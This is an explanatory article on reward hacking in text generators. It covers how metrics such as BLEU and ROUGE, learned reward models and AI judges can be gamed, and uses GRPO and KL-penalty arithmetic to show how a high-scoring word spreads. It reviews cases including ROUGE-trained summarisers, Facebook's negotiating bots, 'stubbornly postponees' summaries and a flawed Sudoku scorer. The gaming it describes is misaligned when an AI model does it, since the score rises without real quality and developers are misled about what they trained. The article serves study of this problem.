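# Repeated High-Scoring Words as Evidence of Reward Hacking in Text Generators

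## What is reward hacking in a text generator?

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises a score without serving the score's purpose, and that sometimes works against it. A text generator is any program that writes text, such as a translation system or a chatbot. It can reward hack simply by overusing a word that raises its score. The problem is older than chatbots, and the clearest example comes from machine translation.

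BLEU, an automatic metric for grading translations, compares a machine's output with a human translation, called the reference. The obvious measure is word precision, the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference. The 2002 paper that introduced BLEU shows the flaw in this measure with a constructed example. The reference is "The cat is on the mat", and the output is "the the the the the the the". All seven words occur in the reference, so the output scores 7/7. A decent attempt such as "The cat sat on the mat" scores only 5/6, because "sat" has no match. BLEU therefore caps the credit for each word at the number of times it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the gibberish drops to 2/7 and the decent attempt keeps its 5/6.

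Even with the cap, a very short output can get a high precision score. An output of just the word "the" has one word and one match, which is within the cap, so its precision is a perfect 1. Lecture slides from Stanford (2010) use this case to explain BLEU's brevity penalty, a deduction for outputs that are too short. The slides also describe gaming the metric as changing the output in a way that raises BLEU but doesn't improve quality.

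The intended goal in this example is an accurate English sentence about a cat. The score, or proxy reward, is a number used in place of that goal because a computer can calculate it thousands of times an hour. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward as misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. Plain word precision is misspecified in this sense because it ranks seven copies of "the" above a nearly correct sentence.

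### From a score to a habit

A bad metric does little harm while people use it only to grade finished translations, but it causes trouble when developers train a generator to score higher on it.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and the text so far, and the software picks the next token according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, the generator is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns these probabilities.

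Training then repeats three steps, as Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, a scorer gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a policy write 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, then made answers that scored above their prompt's average more likely and those below it less likely. They repeated this process 200 times, for a total of about 100,000 answers. The intended goal affects training only through the scores, so training has many chances to find the scorer's errors.

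### What does the scoring

Scorers differ in where their numbers come from, and hence in how a word can earn more than it deserves.

BLEU counts the words and short word sequences that an output shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE, a family of metrics common in summarisation, also measures overlap. Such metrics are quick to compute and transparent, but they measure only wording. They can therefore score a bad translation above a good one if the bad one shares more words with the reference.

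A reward model is a neural network that has learned to score answers from human preferences. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train the network to give the picked answers higher scores. The usual method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is then

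$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. A score of 7 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

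The formula has no term for the reason behind a choice, so a network can learn to reward particular words. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which every translation containing "united nations" in the training data happens to be good. A network can fit such data by giving the phrase itself a high score. A generator trained against that network may then produce "united nations" almost every time, surrounded by gibberish. Such a phrase is a high-value token, a term for any token or phrase that raises the score by more than it improves the text.

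An AI judge is a language model that developers prompt to grade answers, often against a reference answer or a rubric (a written list of criteria). This saves the cost of human graders but has its own weaknesses. According to Wang and colleagues, the score reflects the judging model's blind spots and linguistic biases. Baldo and colleagues observe that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. If a rubric for short stories asks for a vivid setting but doesn't mention repetition, a story can describe the same moonlit harbour four times without losing points.

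In mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid these scorers by having a program check the final answer or test the code. Developers can train against such checks for much longer before the score stops being useful. No equivalent check exists for open-ended writing such as counselling replies and stories, where much of the trouble with repeated words arises.

Before reinforcement learning begins, developers usually keep a copy of the model, called the reference model. During training, they subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the copy's. This is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is meant to keep the policy close to a model that already writes fluent text. A string of seven "the"s is very improbable under the reference model,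 so it would have to raise the score a lot to outweigh the penalty. Without enough restraint, optimisation can go wrong, and Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and large numbers of special characters as the results. However, the penalty measures only distance from the reference model, so a useful change lowers the score as much as a useless change of the same size.

### How bad does the text have to get?

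Reward hacking is often discussed alongside specification gaming and Goodhart's law. Specification gaming is the broader term, and it means meeting an objective as written while defeating what its designers intended. In one boat-racing game, for example, a program went round in circles hitting targets because this earned points faster than finishing the race. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a general observation about measurement, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

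Researchers agree on the rough meaning of reward hacking but differ on how much damage it requires. Wang and colleagues use the term when training pushes the policy towards high-scoring outputs while worsening performance on the true objective. Pang and colleagues say the term commonly means that the score rises while the true reward falls or stays flat. Their own, looser definition covers any undesirable pattern in low-quality text that the model converges on while earning high rewards. They prefer the phrase "reward gaming" because "hacking" can also cover tampering with the scoring mechanism, which a generator that merely repeats a word does not do. Baldo and colleagues include cases where the score rises with no gain in quality, but in their experiments they use a decline on an outside benchmark as the signal.

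The choice between the strict and looser definitions matters for small verbal habits. Suppose that a chatbot's answers become more accurate over a training run, but nearly all of them also begin to open with "Certainly!", one of the stock phrases that Lambert lists as signs of over-optimisation in early chat models. The answers have improved on average by the intended goal, so the strict definition, which requires them to get worse, does not apply to the run as a whole. This is true even if the habit developed only because the scorer gave higher scores to answers with "Certainly!" in them. The looser definition can include the habit, but somebody has to decide that it is undesirable. The strict definition requires measuring the intended goal, which was so hard to measure that developers used a proxy instead.

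The broad sense of reward hacking is more practical for repeated words. It covers any behaviour that raises the score without serving the intended goal, whether or not it also harms that goal. How much harm a particular habit does has to be checked case by case.

### What it looks like on the page

The most obvious form is repetition of a word or phrase within one output. The seven "the"s are the extreme case, and real examples are messier. Pang and colleagues print a translation that starts sensibly, with foster children in fiction, and then breaks down into repeating "and then, you know". Nearly 40% of its three-token sequences are repeats, compared with an average of 12% in human reference translations of passages of similar length.

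*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) treats a rise in n-gram repetition (an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens) as a common sign of reward hacking, on the grounds that AI judges tend to overlook redundant wording. A small language model scored 11.51 on the paper's repetition measure before reinforcement learning, 13.58 after training on rubric scores, and 7.52 after training with the paper's own method. The original model therefore already had repetition that training could remove before any rubric rewarded it, and training on rubric scores added a modest two points or so.

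Repetition across answers is easier to miss because each answer may look fine. The same word or phrase turns up in many outputs to unrelated prompts. When Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write counselling replies with only a reward model scoring them, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel run on short stories, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One story set in space is harmless, as is one reply that opens with "Okay", but the researchers note that it is a problem when most replies open that way. Detecting the pattern therefore requires comparing many answers, preferably to prompts that have little in common.

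The remaining form is the near-empty answer, which at the extreme contains only one rewarded phrase. The single word "the" was a hypothetical example in the discussion of BLEU. Pang and colleagues got something close to this when they trained a summariser against a network that judged whether a summary was faithful to a set of news articles. Over 90% of the resulting summaries were no more than two tokens long. Such a short summary contains almost nothing that could be false, and the shortest summary in the network's own training data had seven tokens, so the network had not been trained to judge shorter ones. A count of repeated n-grams would miss an answer like this because it is too short to repeat itself. Its length would reveal it, as would a comparison with other answers if the same phrase keeps coming back.

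The forms can overlap. A translator that output "the the the" for every sentence would repeat words both within each translation and across translations.

A reader who notices one of these patterns, such as an "Okay" at the start of every reply or a galaxy in every story, usually has only the text to go on. The text can show that a phrase recurs, but not that the score favours it. Language models also repeat themselves with no reward involved, and Pang and colleagues note that repetitive text can be highly probable even under a model that has only learned to imitate human writing. A recurring phrase also doesn't establish that the answers have become worse at their job. Checking that takes a held-out judge, a human or machine grader that played no part in the training. Nor does repetition show whether the model is in any sense aiming at a high score, since the training loop would make a high-scoring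 word more likely either way.

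## How does training spread a high-scoring word?

Training can spread a high-scoring word without any part of the process identifying it. A few answers happen to contain the word, the scorer gives them slightly higher scores than the rest, and the next update makes similar answers more likely. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems.

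### Sixteen answers to one prompt

Under GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and an answer's reward matters only in comparison with the others in its group. The result of this comparison is the answer's advantage. Baldo and colleagues, who used groups of 16, subtract the group's mean reward from each answer's reward $r_i$:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{g=1}^{16} r_g .$$

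The sign of the advantage determines whether the update makes an answer more or less likely, and its size determines how strong that effect is.

Suppose that a scorer adds 0.5 to any story containing "galactic", and that the 16 stories in a group are otherwise equally good. If only one story has the word, the bonus raises the group's mean by 0.5/16, or about 0.03. That story's advantage is about +0.47, and each of the other 15 gets about −0.03. The numbers shift as the word becomes common:

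| Stories with the word | Advantage with the word | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | +0.47 | −0.03 |
| 8 of 16 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 15 of 16 | +0.03 | −0.47 |
| 16 of 16 | 0 | no such story |

When all 16 stories have the word, the bonus raises every reward and the mean by 0.5, so it doesn't change any advantage. *DAPO* (2025) describes this effect in mathematics training, where a group of answers that are all correct produces no update. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) shows more generally that the expected update from a prompt is close to zero whenever its answers all receive nearly the same reward.

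The bonus therefore stops changing the policy at saturation, but it never pushes the policy back towards a varied vocabulary. If a later story leaves "galactic" out, that story gets −0.47 and the next update makes the word more likely again.

The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which Baldo and colleagues do not do. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the resulting advantages when rewards take only two values. If a share $p$ of the answers gets the higher reward, their advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, and the advantage of the rest is $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If one story in a group of 16 gets the bonus, its advantage is +3.87 and that of each other story is −0.26. These formulas do not include the size of the bonus, so a bonus of 0.005 would give the same advantages as a bonus of 0.5. This holds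 only if the bonus is the sole difference between the answers. Real answers also differ in quality, and a small bonus then has little effect compared with the other differences. It has the most influence on prompts where the scores would otherwise be nearly equal.

### From rare to common

A model with a single adjustable number shows how the pressure changes over a whole run. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer contains the word, and write it as $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training adjusts $z$, the logit, which can take any value while $p$ stays between 0 and 1. If the word adds a bonus $b$ to the score, it contributes $bp$ to the average reward, and the gradient of that contribution is

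$$\frac{d(bp)}{dz} = b\,p(1-p).$$

With a bonus of 0.5, the gradient is about 0.005 when the word is in 1% of answers, 0.125 when it is in half, and 0.005 again at 99%. The factor $p(1-p)$ is half the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ in whether they contain the word. Group comparison depends on such differences, which are scarce when the word is either rare or nearly universal.

The probability $p$ changes even more unevenly than $z$, because a given step in $z$ changes $p$ least when $p$ is near 0 or 1. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive a speed proportional to $[p(1-p)]^2$ if the gap in advantage stays constant. By that formula, a word found in half of all answers spreads about 640 times as fast as a word found in 1% of them. Going from 1% to 10% takes about three and a half times as long as going from 10% to 90%. A habit can therefore stay rare for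 most of a run and then quickly become common. Dividing by the standard deviation shortens the slow stretches, but the curve keeps its S shape.

A word with a probability of exactly zero would never spread, because no answer would contain it and receive the bonus. Rad and colleagues make the same point about correct solutions, which this kind of training can amplify only if the model already produces them. Language models give almost every word some small probability, so the practical limit is how often the word appears in the samples. A word used in 1% of answers appears in about 15% of groups of 16 answers. Baldo and colleagues sampled 512 answers at each training step, which would include about five with that word. If only one answer in 10,000 used it, it would appear in about one step in 20, and the bonus would have no effect in the other steps.

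The same arithmetic favours one word over others that score equally well. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the push on each outcome equals its advantage multiplied by its current probability. Suppose two closing phrases earn the same bonus, but one appears in 4% of answers and the other in 2%. The first gets twice the push, so its lead widens and its share of the push grows. Sinha and colleagues conclude that nothing in the objective of maximising average reward restores the balance. A model trained with a scorer that favours a dozen phrases equally can therefore end up using only one of them, and which one may depend on a small head start.

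### Where a KL penalty stops the rise

The KL penalty can supply the missing counterforce. With the penalty included, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $R(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of what the best policy looks like. Setting the derivative for each answer's probability to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1, gives $\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_0(y) + R(y)/\beta + c$, where $c$ is the same for every answer. Hence

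$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Adding up the answers with the word and the answers without it gives the result for the word itself. If $p_0$ is the share of the reference model's answers that contain the word, and those answers are otherwise no better or worse than the rest, then

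$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{b/\beta}.$$

The bonus multiplies the word's odds by $e^{b/\beta}$. For a word that starts in 1% of answers and carries a bonus of 0.5, the outcome depends heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

Halving $\beta$ squares the multiplier, as does doubling the bonus. A low starting rate does little to limit the word's spread. At $\beta = 0.05$, even a word found in one answer in 10,000 ends up in about 69% of answers. A small drop in quality limits the spread more, provided that the score reflects it. If using the word lowered the rest of the score by 0.2, the net bonus would be 0.3, and the share at $\beta = 0.1$ would fall from 60% to about 17%.

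The one-logit model gives the same end point as the formula for the odds. The penalty pulls the logit towards its starting value $z_0$, so the net push becomes $p(1-p)\,[\,b - \beta(z - z_0)\,]$, which reaches zero when $z$ has risen by $b/\beta$. The pull continues even once every answer in a group contains the word and the bonus no longer has any effect. Ideal training ends where the net push is zero, but a short run may stop well before that.

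The numbers in the table also hold only if the bonus enters the update at its original size, and dividing by the standard deviation changes that size. By Mroueh's formulas, if the bonus is the only difference between the answers, the advantage of answers with the word exceeds that of answers without it by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is always at least 2. A bonus of 0.5 then has the effect of a bonus of at least 2, so a $\beta$ that looked safe may be far too small.

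Some training recipes omit the KL penalty that slows this spread. Lambert notes that standard implementations of GRPO include the penalty, but *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) points out that DAPO, a later variant, drops it.

### Why the whole answer gets the credit

A language model writes one token at a time, but the scorer usually returns a single number for the whole answer, with no indication of which words produced it. *DeepSeekMath* handles this by giving every token in the answer the same advantage. In the story that received +0.47 for "galactic", every other token also gets +0.47, including the commas and each "the".

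For most tokens, the credit cancels out. "The" also occurs in the other 15 stories, each with an advantage of −0.03, and those 15 small pushes down cancel the one large push up from the winning story. "Galactic" occurs only in the winning story, so nothing cancels its push up. The hero's name may also be unique to that story, in which case it gets the same boost in that update. The name's boost averages out only over many groups, when other stories use the name without the bonus.

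The averaging fails for words that regularly appear with the rewarded one. If stories with "galactic" usually contain "fleet", training makes "fleet" more common too, even though the scorer doesn't reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) demonstrates this effect for unrewarded traits generally.

Training can lead a model to repeat a word within an answer in two ways. If the scorer rewards each occurrence, every extra "galactic" raises the advantage directly. If it gives a single bonus for the word's presence, a second "galactic" adds nothing to the reward, and on average the update does not favour it. Repetition can still increase because the same parameters produce the text at every position, so an update that makes the word more likely in one sentence tends to make it more likely in others, including sentences in a story that has already used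 it.

Rewarded patterns can also spread to text that the reward model does not score. Many current models write out reasoning before their answer. Baldo and colleagues' reward model scored only the answer, but repeated patterns also appeared in the reasoning. The researchers propose that, because the reasoning is part of the text the model continues from, patterns that the reward favours in the answer may carry over into the reasoning.

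### A test with a known bonus

In ordinary training, nobody knows whether a word earns a bonus or how large it is. So Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added the bonus themselves. (This is not the Wang of the reward hacking survey.) Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two AI judges. One grades the answer against a rubric, giving a clean score from 0 to 1. The other checks only for a chosen feature. The training reward is the clean score, plus 0.5 if the feature is present.

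The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small four-billion-parameter language model. Both judges were copies of the larger Qwen3.5-27B. Some runs used instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct, and others used health questions from HealthBench. For each dataset, the researchers rewarded one feature per run: particular words, a warm or reassuring tone, a fixed format, or self-praise (remarks about how well the answer meets the request). In the runs that rewarded particular words, they rewarded "empower" and its relatives in the instruction tasks and the closing phrase "feel free" in the health questions.

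The researchers dated the onset of hacking using the average gap between the training reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers that showed the feature. For each of 12 pairs of thresholds, they recorded the first step at which both measures passed, and they took the most common step as the onset. With a bonus of 0.5, the gap reaches its lowest threshold, 0.08, when about 16% of answers receive the bonus.

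| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset step (range over thresholds) | Early odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "empower" | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| Instructions | format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| Instructions | self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
| Instructions | tone | none | not given |
| Health | tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| Health | "feel free" | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| Health | self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
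| Health | format | none | not given |

Reward hacking developed in six of the eight runs, where the training reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. Both word bonuses took effect within about the first hundred steps, and self-praise took more than four times as long.

The last column of the table may explain the difference. It compares the odds of finding the feature in good answers (clean score above 0.5) with the odds in the rest, over the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in good answers. Within each task, features with higher ratios had earlier onsets. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on quality makes a feature found mostly in good answers more frequent before the bonus has much effect, but works against the spread of a feature found mostly in poor answers. The bonus eventually outweighed the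 pressure against such features, even for self-praise.

However, there were only six runs, and the features differ in other ways. In the one-logit model, a higher starting rate alone would make the onset earlier, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. The researchers also caution that the onset is when the habit became stable, not when the feature first appeared.

The "feel free" run fits the predicted S-curve well. With a bonus of 0.5, the phrase took 93 steps to reach 20% prevalence and only 18 more to reach 60%. When Wang and colleagues repeated the run with other bonuses, the phrase reached 20% at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 80 with a bonus of 1.0. Doubling the bonus from 0.5 to 1.0 therefore shortened the time to 20% by only 13 steps, whereas the simplest one-logit model would have halved it. Dividing by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, would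 explain at least part of this shortfall.

After its onset, a habit grew faster if the model could produce it easily. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature 300 times, and it succeeded 100% of the time for the words, 98.67% for tone, 95% for self-praise and only 66% for format. Format was also the only feature that did not surge in the 100 steps after onset, and raising its bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed how fast it spread. Single words are about as easy to produce as any feature can be, so they are good candidates for fast growth.

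No hacking emerged for tone in the instruction tasks or for format in the health questions. Wang and colleagues think the model came across both features too rarely in their setting, and that longer training might have changed the result. This explanation fits the one-logit model, but they did not test it with longer training.

The habits also hurt performance outside the training reward. On a separate instruction-following benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without any bonus. With the bonus for "empower", it scored 27.3, lower than before training. The "feel free" bonus did less damage. On HealthBench, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus but only to 44.4 with it, so the bonus removed about two-thirds of the gain. Of these two word runs, only the "empower" run clearly meets the strict definition of reward hacking, which requires performance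 to get worse. The bonus for self-praise was the most harmful, with scores of 23.7 on the instruction benchmark and 36.1 on HealthBench, both well below the model's scores before training.

These losses come from one small model trained with a bonus worth half the clean score's range. A bias that arises by accident may be much weaker. The clean score is also an AI judge's opinion, although in a spot check it differed from the researchers' own grades by only 0.095 on average. The damage did not show up in every outside test. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses an AI judge to compare answers, the "empower" model scored 9.5, above the 8.5 of the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favours some of the same habits.

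## What happened when text generators were trained on automatic metrics?

In the CHERRL runs, the researchers knew which words earned a bonus because they had added it themselves. In the best-known cases from before 2025, researchers trained summarisers, negotiating bots and translators on ordinary scores, without planning to reward any particular word, and found odd patterns in the output afterwards.

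### Summaries that scored well and read badly

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, started with a model trained to imitate human-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. They then trained one copy by reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L and another on a mixture of ROUGE-L and imitation. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the output and the human-written summary, with gaps allowed. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it. The first column below shows ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words.

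| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the highest ROUGE score and the worst ratings on both counts. This meets even the strict definition of reward hacking, because the score rose while quality fell.

Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button ends "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the imitation model's summary of the same article. It also incorrectly states that Button, rather than Lewis Hamilton, finished ahead of Nico Rosberg. Most of those words appear in the reference in a sentence about Hamilton, so ROUGE-1 still counts them as matches.

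The most common readability problem was short, broken-off sentences near the end of the summaries. These fragments were probably rewarded because each adds a few words that might match the reference, and ROUGE doesn't measure whether they form a sentence. Looping phrases could not appear because the researchers' software blocked any three-token sequence from occurring twice. When Paulus and colleagues instead used ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, as the reward, they got a different problem, with summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

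Other researchers took the warning seriously. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) leaves the ROUGE-only model out of its score comparison because that model's summaries are hard to read. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) adopts the mixed training to keep summaries readable.

### The bots with the "secret language"

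The most famous case of repetition comes from a project at Facebook, and much of the newspaper coverage was wrong. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built bots that negotiate over a few books, hats and balls. Each bot has its own private values for the items, adding up to 10 points. Its score is the value of the items it gets, or zero if the two sides fail to agree.

Lewis and colleagues first trained bots to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then had them practise against another bot to raise their scores. They found that updating both bots during practice "led to divergence from human language", so they updated only one and added an imitation update after every four reinforcement learning updates.

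A transcript that is not in the paper then reached the press. One bot says "balls have zero to me to me to me" and continues in the same way, and the other replies "i i can i i i everything else". Newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down after they invented their own language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) corrected this within days, explaining that nobody had shut down an AI and that the researchers had changed the system so that they could understand its output. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) gives the same account, based on an interview with Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers. They wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so a private shorthand was not useful to them.

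It is less clear whether the repetition meant anything. Kahn reads the repeated "i" as a count, making the reply mean "I'll have three, and you have everything else." The Register took the exchange for nonsense. The score measured the value of the deal correctly but had no term for English. Repeating "to me" might have helped the bots reach good deals, or it might have made no difference to the score and spread because nothing penalized it. The transcript alone doesn't show which happened, so it is weak evidence that "to me" was a high-value phrase.

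The bots in the paper wrote mostly fluent English, but those trained or programmed to maximise points tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. This worked better on the bot trained only by imitation than on people. The strongest version, which also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation, averaged 8.3 points against that bot but only 4.6 against people. Many people preferred to walk away with nothing, and only 57.2% of its negotiations with them ended in a deal, compared with 76.5% for the imitation-trained bot.

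This version also often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that such openings usually came near the end of the human negotiations, so the bot's simulations predicted that an offer beginning this way would be accepted.

### One phrasing for every prompt

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, using a reward model instead of ROUGE. People preferred these summaries to human-written ones. The researchers then trained much further against an earlier version of the reward model, until higher scores tended to go to summaries people liked less.

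Stiennon and colleagues printed eight summaries from a policy trained past that point. The posts cover topics like taking up gymnastics, a broken fridge and a roommate's rent, yet all eight summaries contain "???", "negatively effecting", "pls" and some form of the non-word "thoghtwise". Six describe somebody as acting "stubbornly", and in four of those the person "stubbornly postponees" something. The summaries still convey the gist of each post, but the researchers describe them as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies.

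The policy reached this point only after extreme training, when its KL divergence from the original model was about 250. Generating 2,048 summaries and keeping the highest-scoring one gives a divergence of only $\log 2048 - 2047/2048$, or about 6.6.

The pleading tone may come from a bias in the reward model. The researchers took summaries of posts from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time, compared with about 26% for the model with 6.7 billion. The policy that wrote "pls halp" was trained against a reward model of the smaller size, and a plea for help fits that bias, although the tests did not include the phrase itself.

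The larger reward model did worse on one comparison, however. Given a choice between a post's title and the same title written twice, it preferred the doubled title about 42% of the time, compared with about 15% for the smaller model.

A text generator can overuse a single word even when the scorer has made no obvious mistake. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot. With the weakest KL penalty they tried, over 40% of the questions did so, compared with 3.7% for an untrained question writer, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The word did help to draw offensive replies, but the questions became less varied. The researchers also wanted variety, which the score did not measure.

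### Where a learned scorer goes wrong

Pang and colleagues identified three reasons why a scorer trained on labelled examples would overrate a pattern: wrong labels, accidental correlations in the labelled data, and text unlike anything in that data.

The researchers demonstrated each cause with Sudoku, because a program can check whether a finished grid is valid. The generator received the first 36 to 80 numbers of a valid grid, read row by row, and had to write the rest. A small neural network scored the result by estimating the probability that the grid was valid. In each version, the researchers built a different flaw into the scoring network's training data.

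| Flaw in the scorer's data | Scorer's test accuracy | Average score in training | Valid grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of examples mislabelled, all ending in 7 | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
| Almost every invalid grid has a repeated number among its last nine | 99.9% | about 0.96 | about 7% |
| Every example ends in 1 | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

The second row covers the first 1,500 training steps. In all three versions, the scorer looked excellent on its own test data, but most of the generator's grids were invalid.

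The scorer for the first version learned from a million grids, half of them labelled valid. That half included 500 invalid grids, which were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. The 99.3% test accuracy could not reveal the problem, because the test examples came from the same data and accepting a grid ending in 7 counted as correct. When Pang and colleagues tried 1,000 other full-length invalid grids ending in 7, the scorer accepted every one.

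After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the generator's outputs ended in 7, although only 0.1% of correct continuations do. A generator that imitated the grids labelled valid, including the 500 mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. The same few errors therefore did far more damage when the generator optimized a score containing them than when it imitated examples containing them.

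A scorer can learn an accidental correlation even when every label is right. In the second Sudoku version, 99.9% of the invalid grids in the scorer's data had a repeated number among the last nine, so the scorer could do very well by checking for that alone. Most of the generator's outputs avoided such repeats, but 92.8% of the outputs without them were wrong in some other way. These wrong grids scored 0.983 on average, almost as high as the 0.999 for correct ones. The generator exploited a lack of repetition, which no count of repeated tokens would flag.

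The same cause produced a repeated token in a real translation task. Experts had marked the most serious errors in a set of Chinese-to-English translations, up to five in each. Pang and colleagues trained a scorer on these marks to score each token separately, and then trained a translation model on its scores. The experts had left 98.3% of ellipses ("...") unmarked, presumably because an ellipsis is rarely a serious error. The scorer gave ellipses close to the maximum score throughout training, and they spread to more than three-quarters of the translations.

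The total score rose, but the translations did not improve on BLEU, the word-matching metric, which this training did not use. The translator's BLEU score was 23.1 before reinforcement learning, and in several runs it never rose above 21.0 afterwards. BLEU is a crude measure, but the examples the researchers print from other runs leave little doubt that the training damaged the translations.

In one of those runs, the favoured word was "conduct". It made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the experts' data, and about 95% of its occurrences were free of marked errors. In the reference translation, countries had reported evidence of Zika transmission, but the translator wrote that they "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". In another run, the translator began to use "in accordance with" often. Pang and colleagues had retrained both the scorer and the translator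 for these runs, so either could have caused the change in favoured wording.

A scorer's behaviour on text unlike its training data is largely due to chance. In the third Sudoku version, every training example ended in 1. The scorer accepted only 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in another number.

The near-empty summaries described earlier have the same cause. Pang and colleagues concede that these summaries may technically be faithful to the articles, but nobody had labelled summaries that short as acceptable.

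Their remaining example concerns BLEURT, a neural network trained on expert ratings of translations. They used it to train a German-to-English translation model, whose BLEURT score on test passages rose from 63.9 to 65.5. But on passages longer than 180 tokens, the translations grew more repetitive as the score rose. During training, translations in which over 40% of three-token sequences were repeats averaged 42.7 on BLEURT, compared with 42.3 for translations with under 20%.

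A gap of 0.4 is too small to show that BLEURT rewarded repetition, but it does show that repetition did not lower the translator's score. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data were that repetitive, so the metric had few examples from which to learn that they were bad. The ellipses were different because they received high scores themselves. Repetition also persisted under a stronger KL penalty.

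Pang and colleagues also put the negotiating bots' unintelligible sentences in this group, because the score did not cover them. None of the three causes applies to ROUGE, because it is a fixed formula that is not trained on labels.

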